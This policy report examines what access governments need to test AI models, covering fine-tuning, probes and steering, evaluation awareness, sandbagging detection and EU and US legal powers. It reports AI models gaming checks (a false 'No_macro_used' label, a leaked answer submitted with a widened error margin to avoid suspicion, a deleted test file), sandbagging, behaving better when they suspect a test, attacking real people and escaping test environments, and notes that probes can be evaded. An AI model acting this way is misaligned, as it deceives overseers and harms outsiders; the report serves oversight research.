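The case for fine-tuning access is strongest when a developer plans to release the weights, as Moonshot did with its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, according to Forkast. Testing only the released version would miss what people could make it do by fine-tuning it.

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can retrain it as freely as an open-weight model. How much this should concern officials depends on how likely a theft is and on what the thief could already download. *TamperBench* reports that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only several months, so the most useful question is what a stolen model would let the thief do that a downloaded one would not.

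Customer fine-tuning justifies a narrower test. Google offers it for some Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). For this test, testers should use the same service as customers and leave its filters on, because the danger is what a customer could get past them. Che and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid the refusals of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. When testing for the risks of theft or open release, testers should have the filters off.

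Fine-tuning is harder to justify if attackers can only send prompts to a closed model. It may provide a margin of safety or help to explain a suspicious failure, but testers can measure the threat more directly by prompting a version that doesn't refuse requests. Fine-tuning is also not a good way to test how well the developer's filters work or how the unmodified model tends to behave, since training can change the behaviour that testers want to observe.

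### What it costs the developer

The weights can stay on the developer's machines, so fine-tuning access carries much less risk of theft than handing over a copy. But the developer has to make its training system safe for outsiders to use, review their requests and host each altered model.

The cost of computing depends on what the test is meant to find out. A short supervised run on a hundred examples is a small expense for a company that trains these models, while matching the attacker in the gpt-oss study could cost more than a million dollars. That study also used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which are valuable trade secrets. Officials who want an equally thorough test can ask the developer to run it under outside supervision. This protects the methods but leaves the testers dependent on the developer's effort. Testers who do the training themselves are more independent,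 but they may do it less well and underestimate what the model can do.

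## Access to weights and internal activity

Testers can use fine-tuning to find out what they can make a model do, but they learn much less from it about why the model behaved well in a test or whether it will keep doing so afterwards. Two models with different aims may give the same answers to every question a tester thinks to ask. White-box access lets testers look for differences in the models' weights and internal activity.

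### How testers read and alter internal activity

When a model processes a fragment of text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers. A single number means little, but some patterns across the numbers tend to occur with particular ideas. A probe is a small calculation that looks for one such pattern. To build a probe for "this is a test", Anthropic generated prompts that described the same situations with and without a statement that they were tests. It averaged the model's activity over each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a pattern called a direction, and testers can measure how strongly it appears in the model's activity during a new conversation.

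A probe detects only what its builders thought to look for. Anthropic also describes two broader tools in its system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that splits the model's activity into a large number of components, called features, many of which match recognisable ideas such as malware or avoiding suspicion. An activation verbalizer turns the activity at one point in the text into a short English description.

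Testers can also change the activity while the model runs, which researchers call steering. They add a direction to strengthen an idea, or subtract it to weaken the idea, and watch how the model's behaviour changes. This can show whether an idea found by a probe affects what the model does. Any interference might change behaviour, so Anthropic repeats the test with meaningless directions, such as the difference between a sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

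Gradients help testers search for failures. A gradient measures how much a result would change with a slight change to each number that feeds into it. Developers use gradients to train models, and a tester can also use them to attack one. The tester picks a harmful answer, and the gradient suggests which changes to the prompt, or to the internal activity, would make that answer more likely. A tester who has only output probabilities must try a change to find out whether it helps.

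One of Anthropic's examples shows what reading the activity can add. During training, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (short programs that automate steps in a document) in a task. It used them anyway, and at the top of its script it set an unused label, "No_macro_used", to "True". Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but at that line the verbalizer produced descriptions such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anyone who read the script could have spotted the macros and the false label without special access. The verbalizer's descriptions added a likely motive, though Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning caused the behaviour.

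In a second case, an earlier version of the model ran a database search that was too broad and saw an answer it was not supposed to see. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features linked to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and the model then submitted the answer with an artificially wide margin of error to avoid suspicion. The model's written reasoning already revealed the cover-up, but the internal evidence helped to distinguish the accident from what the model did next.

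### Finding models that hide something

Anthropic chose these examples after the fact, so they are weak evidence that outsiders would have found the same things. Blind exercises provide better evidence. In one that Anthropic ran in 2025, teams with different kinds of access, including one with only an API, searched a model for a hidden objective. That exercise inspired the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, which added honest models with odd habits to see whether investigators would wrongly accuse them.

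Taylor and colleagues gave a small team five models, two of which were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. The team had the weights from the start. In the first phase, which lasted 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. They judged only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they declared fit for release was sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They corrected two verdicts but abandoned the one they had got right, so they ended with two of the five correct.

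| Method | Access it needs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading transcripts and varying prompts | Black-box | Missed one sandbagging model and cast suspicion on every honest one |
| Probes for deception | Internal activity | Pointed to one sandbagging model on many tasks, but raised false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders, random noise in the activity, and probes for sandbagging | Internal activity or weights | Showed some promise, but only after the researchers knew the answers |
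| Training on one correct answer | Fine-tuning | Restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, but also improved some honest ones |

The investigators would have done somewhat better in the first phase if they had relied more on the probes. But the probes were hard to interpret and check, and they reacted to harmless quirks such as an honest model's use of double negatives. Training on a correct answer was the best way both to detect sandbagging and to undo it. Later analysis suggests that the team would probably have caught the second sandbagging model and cleared one more honest model if it had had time to run the same training on them.

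Simple methods, such as reading transcripts and changing prompts, did better in a practice round where the models' concealment was simpler and easier to catch. They mostly worked, although the team still missed one sandbagging model.

The game may also have made the probes look more effective than they are. The rules barred the model builders from training their models to evade detectors that read internal activity, and Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training succeeded. A developer that knows which probes a government uses could train its model to evade them, so testers have the same reason to keep their probes private as their questions.

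Le and colleagues show that internal methods have since become better at recovering hidden abilities. The institute has moved on to the wider problem of how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examines this problem, drawing on 25 expert interviews.

### Evaluation awareness

Audits are getting harder partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model could pass every test and still cause harm in use if it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this awareness "verbalized" when the model mentions it in its answer or written reasoning, and "unverbalized" when only the model's internal activity suggests it.

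On 2 December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model's aims match what its developer intends). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, also gives this figure. The figure does not measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated or changed its behaviour as a result.

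Anthropic's own figure for the same model comes closer to measuring that, but it is lower and covers different tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used tools that read internal activity to review transcripts of automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an official cannot tell how far to discount the results.

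Outside testers have already had to discount some test results. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it had learned much about the model's alignment, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model named evaluation awareness as its primary concern with the alignment assessment, according to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The AI Security Institute gives a similar caution about its own tests for sabotage.

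Unverbalized awareness is harder to deal with because testers who read only the model's text will miss it. In its study of Mythos Preview, Anthropic first removed test conversations that openly mentioned evaluation. In the rest, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, mostly without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. To check for false alarms, Anthropic applied the same verbalizer to about 2,700 turns of ordinary work inside the company. It found signs of awareness in only seven, although Anthropic accepts that false alarms might be more common in real work with higher stakes.

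### What happens when testers suppress awareness

To find out what a model would do if it didn't suspect a test, testers have to change its suspicion while keeping the task the same. Counting how often it suspects a test does not reveal this.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning and found that suspecting a test made the model behave noticeably better. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

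A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing this down, and editing the text cannot remove that suspicion. Anthropic therefore steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from three directions in its internal activity that Anthropic associated with recognising a test, noticing monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The steered model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more, with the largest increase in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and the model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

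This gives a rough estimate of how much of the good behaviour depended on the model suspecting a test. Anthropic steered about as hard as it could without making the model's output strange, so some awareness may have remained. The steering may also have weakened something else, such as a general wariness of suspicious requests, which a developer would want the model to keep in real use.

Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. During one of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly,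 it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is not real.

These methods could help settle a dispute that arose from the same incident. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More runs of the same test would not settle the question, because the models would be expected to behave well in either case. Suppressing their awareness of tests might, because the improvement would be expected to shrink only if that awareness had caused it.

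### Apollo Research's case for deeper access

In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* argued that outside testers should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box test results. Governments that cannot look inside a model may soon be unable to check developers' claims that it will stay under human control.

Apollo wants outside testers to have, at a minimum, access to unedited reasoning text, fine-tuning, a version with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and the model's internal activity. If a developer uses steering in its own tests to make the model less aware that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside testers to have an equivalent. More generally, it proposes that outsiders get the same kinds of access that the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that outsiders do not need it or that an alternative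 works as well.

Apollo's premise that awareness of being tested always affects results goes further than the evidence. The effect on o3 was large, but suppressing awareness in Mythos Preview had a limited effect on deception, which is Apollo's speciality. Anthropic also saw no obvious difference in the model's scores on test scenarios that provoked especially high rates of unverbalized awareness. But both Mythos Preview findings come from its developer, which supports Apollo's argument that outsiders should be able to run such tests themselves. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since its business is testing models and deeper access would bring it more work.

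Apollo's strongest figures also came from a method that needs less access than its paper's title suggests. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning and having it continue from the edited text. Ordinary customers can't do this, but a developer could allow it through an API without revealing any internal activity. An official who wants to know whether a model's good behaviour depends on suspecting a test can ask for this access first, and for steering if the model shows signs of suspicions it does not write down.

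Apollo argues that access to internal activity is useful because training is less able to suppress a signal there than in a model's words. That may be true, but the work on evading detectors that Taylor and colleagues cite shows that suppression is still possible.

### When internal tools mislead, and when simpler methods do as well

The two tools Anthropic used to detect awareness, a noisy probe and a verbalizer, agreed only weakly with each other. In another case, Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told not to modify such files. The verbalizer found signs that the model was thinking about a grader across roughly a tenth of the text, while the sparse autoencoder found none. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that its autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may be right, but a tester with only these two methods would have had no good way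 to decide which to trust.

Steering can also do the opposite of what testers expect. When Anthropic amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model became less likely to search for passwords and other credentials, because it stopped and refused the task as unsafe. Weakening the feature also reduced these searches, but in that case the model did the task by ordinary means. A tester who amplified the feature once and saw fewer password searches could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about what it does. Strengthening patterns linked to feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more common.

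Anthropic wanted to know why some kinds of misbehaviour had become more common in the later stages of training, but struggled to trace the change to particular features. In some cases it found the cause through a plain text search of the training data for phrases or commands that the model had used while misbehaving. An official with a similar question may learn more from such a search, which the developer's staff could run, than from access to internal activity.

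### Which questions need white-box access

Most tests of dangerous ability do not need access to a model's internal activity, because a successful attack is convincing whether or not the model suspected a test. If testers think a model is hiding an ability, fine-tuning is a better first step than probing, because it can bring the ability out rather than only suggest that it exists.

The case for this access is stronger when testers are looking for hidden aims, because a model that pursues one carefully will give ordinary answers to ordinary questions. Internal activity can provide evidence of intent that the model's text leaves out, as it did with the false macro label, but it cannot yet rule out hidden aims. The investigators in the institute's game had full weights and a deception probe, and still recommended releasing a model that was hiding its abilities.

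Testers with full weights can also miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, although gradients allow a more directed search than queries do. One of the two sandbagging models in the institute's game underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and only when the list of tools it could use had its usual layout. The investigators suspected it at first but later changed their minds. If an official fears that someone planted a backdoor, records of the training data and of who could alter that data may be as useful as the weights.

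White-box access is most clearly useful when a model has behaved well and an official must decide whether to trust that behaviour. If the model often identifies scenarios as likely tests, good behaviour on more queries will not settle the question. Testers can make the scenarios more realistic, but the model may still identify them as tests. With white-box access, testers can address the problem directly by suppressing this recognition inside the model, though the methods are still crude.

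### What white-box access costs the developer

White-box testing exposes more about a model than any other testing on the developer's machines, even if the weights never leave them. Testers need to know how the model is built to interpret its activity, and the activity itself can reveal more of the design. Steering Mythos Preview to suppress awareness made it more willing to help people misuse it, so an interface that allows steering can also weaken safeguards.

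Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting work on the developer's premises with escorts, background checks and secure reading rooms, but they warn that a company may have nobody with experience of setting these up.

The tools for examining internal activity also take resources to build. A sparse autoencoder, for example, has to learn from the activity of the model it will examine, which means running a great deal of text through that model and recording the results. Outside testers can do this themselves, which takes considerable time and computing, or borrow the developer's tools. Borrowing takes less of both but leaves testers dependent on tools that the company built and calibrated. They can reduce that dependence by trying the tools on altered models whose hidden behaviour they already know.

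Apollo's proposal for equal access would take fairly little extra work for a company like Anthropic, which has already built tools to look inside its models for its own use. It would require much less of a company that never looks inside its models, and it would give other developers a reason not to start looking.

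## What the European Union can demand under the AI Act

The European Commission has a legal power to insist on testing AI models, whereas the UK's institute needs developers' permission. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, imposes duties on "providers", the companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Providers have extra duties if their models carry "systemic risk", which means risks that arise from a model's high-impact capabilities and could spread widely, for example to public health or security.

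The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, has changed parts of the Act, but apparently not the article on testing models. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows no changes to that article.

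### From documents to access

The Commission can start by demanding documentation and other information from a developer under Article 91. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that technical findings leave out the decisions behind them, such as what a company counted as a conclusive test and when it stopped testing. The paper notes that nothing requires developers to disclose these as decisions. An official can still ask about them, and the answers may show whether further testing is worthwhile.

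Article 92 gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office must consult the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, before evaluating a model on either ground.

- It may check whether a developer complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It may investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

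Under Article 92, the Office must find the documents insufficient before it evaluates a model for compliance. It can investigate systemic risk without that finding, and the words "in particular" mean that it need not wait for an alert either. This weakens the argument in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, that access to a model should be a last resort. Article 92 supports that position only for compliance checks, and only in the sense that documents come before testing.

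Before it requests access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. BSA (2026), a software lobby whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted to make this step compulsory because it might make deeper access unnecessary, but the Commission left it optional. The AI Office still has good reason to hold one, since a request will be hard to carry out if officials misunderstand how the company stores and runs its models.

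The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline for providing access, and the fines for failing to provide it. Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Article 92 doesn't authorise officials to enter a developer's offices and copy a model. If a company would rather risk a fine than provide access, the Commission can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the company has broken the Act. CCIA Europe objected that the Act grants no such interim power over models, but the Commission kept the power.

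The legal basis for daily penalties, the obvious remedy for stalling, is unclear. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a submission for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, pointed out that the rules refer to periodic penalty payments without setting out the grounds, procedure or maximum. The final regulation does not set them out either. Still, a developer cannot simply wait for the Commission's five-year period for imposing a fine to run out, because each request for access restarts it, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court.

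### What the Commission can ask for

The Act mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of secondary rules on how to use the powers in the Act. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 2 lists what access may include:

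- APIs
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify "the system state" during interaction with the model

The list runs from black-box to white-box access. "System state" has no definition either, but it appears to cover internal activity, so "inspect and modify" would include probes and steering. BSA wanted to delete "modify", because Article 92 is a power to evaluate and officials might alter a live model. But testers cannot suppress a model's awareness of a test without modifying something. They can make the change on a separate copy that serves no customers, and the Commission can write that condition into its request.

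The access that the Commission can request may also include, "but is not limited to", every level that the developer gives its own employees, so employee-level access is not the upper limit. According to PPC Land, the Dutch business association AI & Partners complained about the draft because employee access varies between companies. Under this clause, a company that lets many engineers work directly with the weights would have to offer more than one that lets only a few do so.

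The regulation also bars the developer from imposing technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Ordinary customer rate limits could breach this rule if they prevented testers from running enough trials. The Commission can set minimum standards for the performance, response time and volume of access.

BSA pointed out that developers often distribute models through cloud companies whose machines they don't control, and that an open-weight model may run in thousands of places. The final text doesn't limit requests for access to hosting infrastructure to machines the developer controls, although a developer can hardly give access to anyone else's. Officials should therefore specify which machines they want to access. They may not need access to any for an open-weight model, since the Commission can download the weights and run them itself.

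### Whether access to weights means a copy

The implementing regulation lists weights, but the Act does not, so a developer could argue that the Commission has expanded its own powers. Such a regulation cannot go further than the law it implements, as CCIA Europe stressed in its objection to interim measures. BSA made a similar complaint about the access list but conceded that Article 92's wording is "deliberately open-ended".

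The Commission has the better argument that it can request some form of access to weights. The Act expressly allows access to source code, but a model's behaviour depends on its weights and can't be determined from the code alone. It would be odd to read "further appropriate technical means" as including the code but not the weights.

It is less clear whether the Commission can require a copy. Both texts refer to "access", and neither mentions transferring the weights or who should hold them during testing. The regulation uses "submitted" for documents and source code that a developer sends in its defence, which suggests that its drafters could have asked for delivery of the weights had they wanted it. But the list is open, and the Commission could argue that testing on the developer's machines would impede a particular evaluation. An official who needs a copy should therefore request one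 expressly and explain why, because a request for "access to model weights" may not be enough.

BSA's strongest objections are to handing over copies of the weights. It warned that weights are a target for state-backed thieves, and that a European demand would set a precedent for governments with weaker legal protections. But BSA also suggested that the AI Office could work in "secure execution environments that preserve developer custody". Testers can do white-box testing there, so the suggestion weakens BSA's case for removing every reference to weights from the regulation.

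### What limits a request

Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the Commission must state its purpose and reasons, so a developer can check whether the access requested fits that purpose. The Commission would struggle to justify demanding weights if its stated purpose were to check whether a filter on the public product blocks questions about nerve agents. Its decision must also specify the tools, components and conditions of access, so it cannot simply demand "full access to the model".

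Article 2(4) requires the developer to give the Commission access to all the elements of the model that are "necessary" to achieve its objectives. This clearly sets a minimum for what the developer must provide but less clearly limits what the Commission can request, so the word "necessary" gives developers less protection than it may seem to. CCIA Europe relies instead on Article 78(2) of the Act for a limit, since it allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. EU law's general principle of proportionality also applies.

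The Act doesn't explicitly require the Commission to try an API before it asks for weights, or to explain in its decision why an API would not be enough. CCIA Europe wanted API access to be the preferred method, with anything deeper treated separately. Article 74(13) does contain a rule of this kind for the source code of high-risk AI systems, which will make it harder for a developer to argue that the same rule is implied here.

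The regulation also doesn't specify how long testing may last, which Uuk had asked the Commission to address. It doesn't require the Commission to publish results, and it doesn't mention a version of the model without safeguards, which Uuk had also requested.

### How the draft changed

The Commission consulted on a draft implementing regulation for AI Act enforcement proceedings from 12 March to 9 April 2026. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the draft combines broad access powers with tightly structured rights of defence. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* also summarises the draft.

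| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link to purpose | No necessity test, according to BSA | Access must be appropriate to the objectives |
| Employee-level access | May include all levels given to employees | May include those levels, "but is not limited to" them |
| Quality of access | Timely and effective | Without undue delay, and without constraints that materially impede evaluation |
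| Logging | "Disable and remove", as far as necessary | "Disable", as far as necessary |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The changes require access demands to be linked to their purpose and give developers an extra week to defend themselves, though CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks. They also help the Commission by prohibiting obstructive constraints and making it clearer that the list of forms of access is open-ended. Industry's main requests, to remove access to weights and employee-level access, failed.

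### Logging

The Commission may require a developer to disable "any logging measures" that could record its access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this because a developer who can watch the tests could adapt the model to them. BSA replied that without logs a company cannot check that officials used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe added that Article 55 of the Act requires developers to protect models with systemic risk against cyberattack, which is difficult without records of who used them.

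Both concerns are legitimate, and the phrase "to the extent necessary" leaves room to address them, because a developer can log connections and data volumes without recording the tests themselves. These logs matter more as testers get deeper access. If testers can reach the weights and nobody logs their connections, a thief who took over a tester's account could copy the model unnoticed.

### Who carries out the tests

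The AI Office can evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, but a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Uuk noted that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. But he accepted that AI has few qualified evaluators, and proposed not restricting past ties until August 2028.

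The final text requires experts to declare their interests, as Uuk recommended. It does not adopt his proposal to stop them from joining an AI developer for a year afterwards, so an expert could still treat a company leniently in the hope of a job there.

CCIA Europe feared that an expert who evaluates several competitors could leak secrets between them. The Commission must now consider an expert's earlier appointments, but it can still appoint the same person again. Developers can submit reasoned objections to an expert's independence or expertise. The Commission may then end the appointment if the developer "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. That is a high bar for a company with no power to investigate the expert. Experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before the appointment.

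### Models that are not yet on the market

The Commission's power to test a model is least certain before release, when testing is often most useful. Article 92 applies to general-purpose AI models, and the definition in Article 3(63), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* reproduces, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, a model still in development is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so the Commission cannot request access to it.

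The Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. It also seems to apply the Act to accidents during testing. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) goes further and states that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

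Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have yet to agree how far the AI Office's powers reach while a company is still testing a model. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market.

The Commission's view is a stronger basis for imposing duties than for demanding access. Once a company sells a model, the Commission can plausibly ask whether the company assessed the risks during training, and request the records. But it can demand access to an unreleased model only if that model already falls within the definition. The Commission could argue that the exclusion applies only to experiments that never become products, and that a model intended for sale is covered from the beginning. However, the words "before they are placed on the market" seem to describe a model that is intended for sale but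 not yet released.

| Model | The Commission's case for access |
| --- | --- |
| On sale in the EU | Strong, since the Act plainly covers it |
| An earlier snapshot or research version of a model on sale | Arguable, if testers need it to evaluate the model on sale |
| Finished but not yet released | Disputed, because the exclusion appears to apply |
| Used only inside the company, with no plan to sell it | Weak, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market |

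The exclusion for "research, development or prototyping" might not cover a company that uses an unreleased model to run its business. Even then, the Commission would have to explain how a company can be the provider of a model it never placed on the market.

The delay may do limited damage for a closed model, because the Commission can request access on the day of release and have the model withdrawn if the results are bad. Withdrawing an open-weight model after release would be too late, because people could already have downloaded the weights.

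### What the Code of Practice promises outside evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. PPC Land reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it and that Meta declined. A company that doesn't commit to the code must show compliance by other means.

The Code leaves open what counts as "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, including how deeply they may examine a model. According to BSA, Measure 3.5 lets signatories provide access through an API, on their premises or in a secure hardware environment, and doesn't require them to give evaluators the weights.

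BSA argued that the Commission's own power should follow the same standard. But the Code describes what developers agree to offer evaluators, while Article 92 is for cases where the Commission finds a developer's information insufficient or is investigating a systemic risk. A voluntary promise is a poor guide to the most access the Commission can demand in those cases, though it may influence what counts as appropriate. A developer that can show results from independent evaluators who had thorough access has a better argument that the Commission doesn't need more.

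### How the Commission has used its powers so far

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The requests asked, among other things, how companies allow independent external testing, so the Commission can compare their answers with the commitments in the Code. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the requests as the first use of the new powers.

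The next requests arose from incidents in the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews story cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

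No request for access under Article 92 is publicly known. The Commission could open proceedings that may lead to a fine without requesting access, or test a model before opening proceedings. If it finds the companies' replies insufficient, it can argue that the condition for a compliance evaluation is met. But the companies could answer that the incidents happened during research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, so this case may produce the first ruling on unreleased models.

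The Commission also has few people to do the testing. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while the UK's institute has a much larger technical team. Outside evaluators could take on some of the work. In November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. The workshop will also consider whether embedded evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally. The Commission's legal claim to those models is weak, so evaluators may need the developer's agreement to see them.

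## What US orders, agreements and bills provide

Unlike the European Commission, no US agency has statutory power to order a developer to open its model to testers. Federal officials test models under agreements that developers choose to sign, and the proposals to compel access are still bills or drafts. How freely developers sign is debatable, because in June 2026 the government used export controls to remove two of Anthropic's models from public use.

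### Reports and audits without access to the model

Some US measures give officials information about a model but don't let them test it. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. This requirement gave officials no right to repeat the tests. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress.

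California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have laws on advanced AI. California's requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. A federal bill would override all three laws, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that bill describes their shared subject as transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State officials can learn through such requirements what a company or its auditor found, but the requirements do not give them a right to query a model or inspect its weights.

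The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the government even less. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI) signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave
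- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The auditors report to the company's board, not to the government. Their task is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An auditor could do that without measuring the model's capabilities, and the Accord doesn't specify how deeply the auditor may examine the model.

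The companies agreed on dates in December. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the first board committee review by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

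Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the Accord as a path towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The Accord is mainly of indirect use to an official who wants to test a model, because the official can ask a company that has commissioned a thorough audit for the results.

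### Testing by agreement with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

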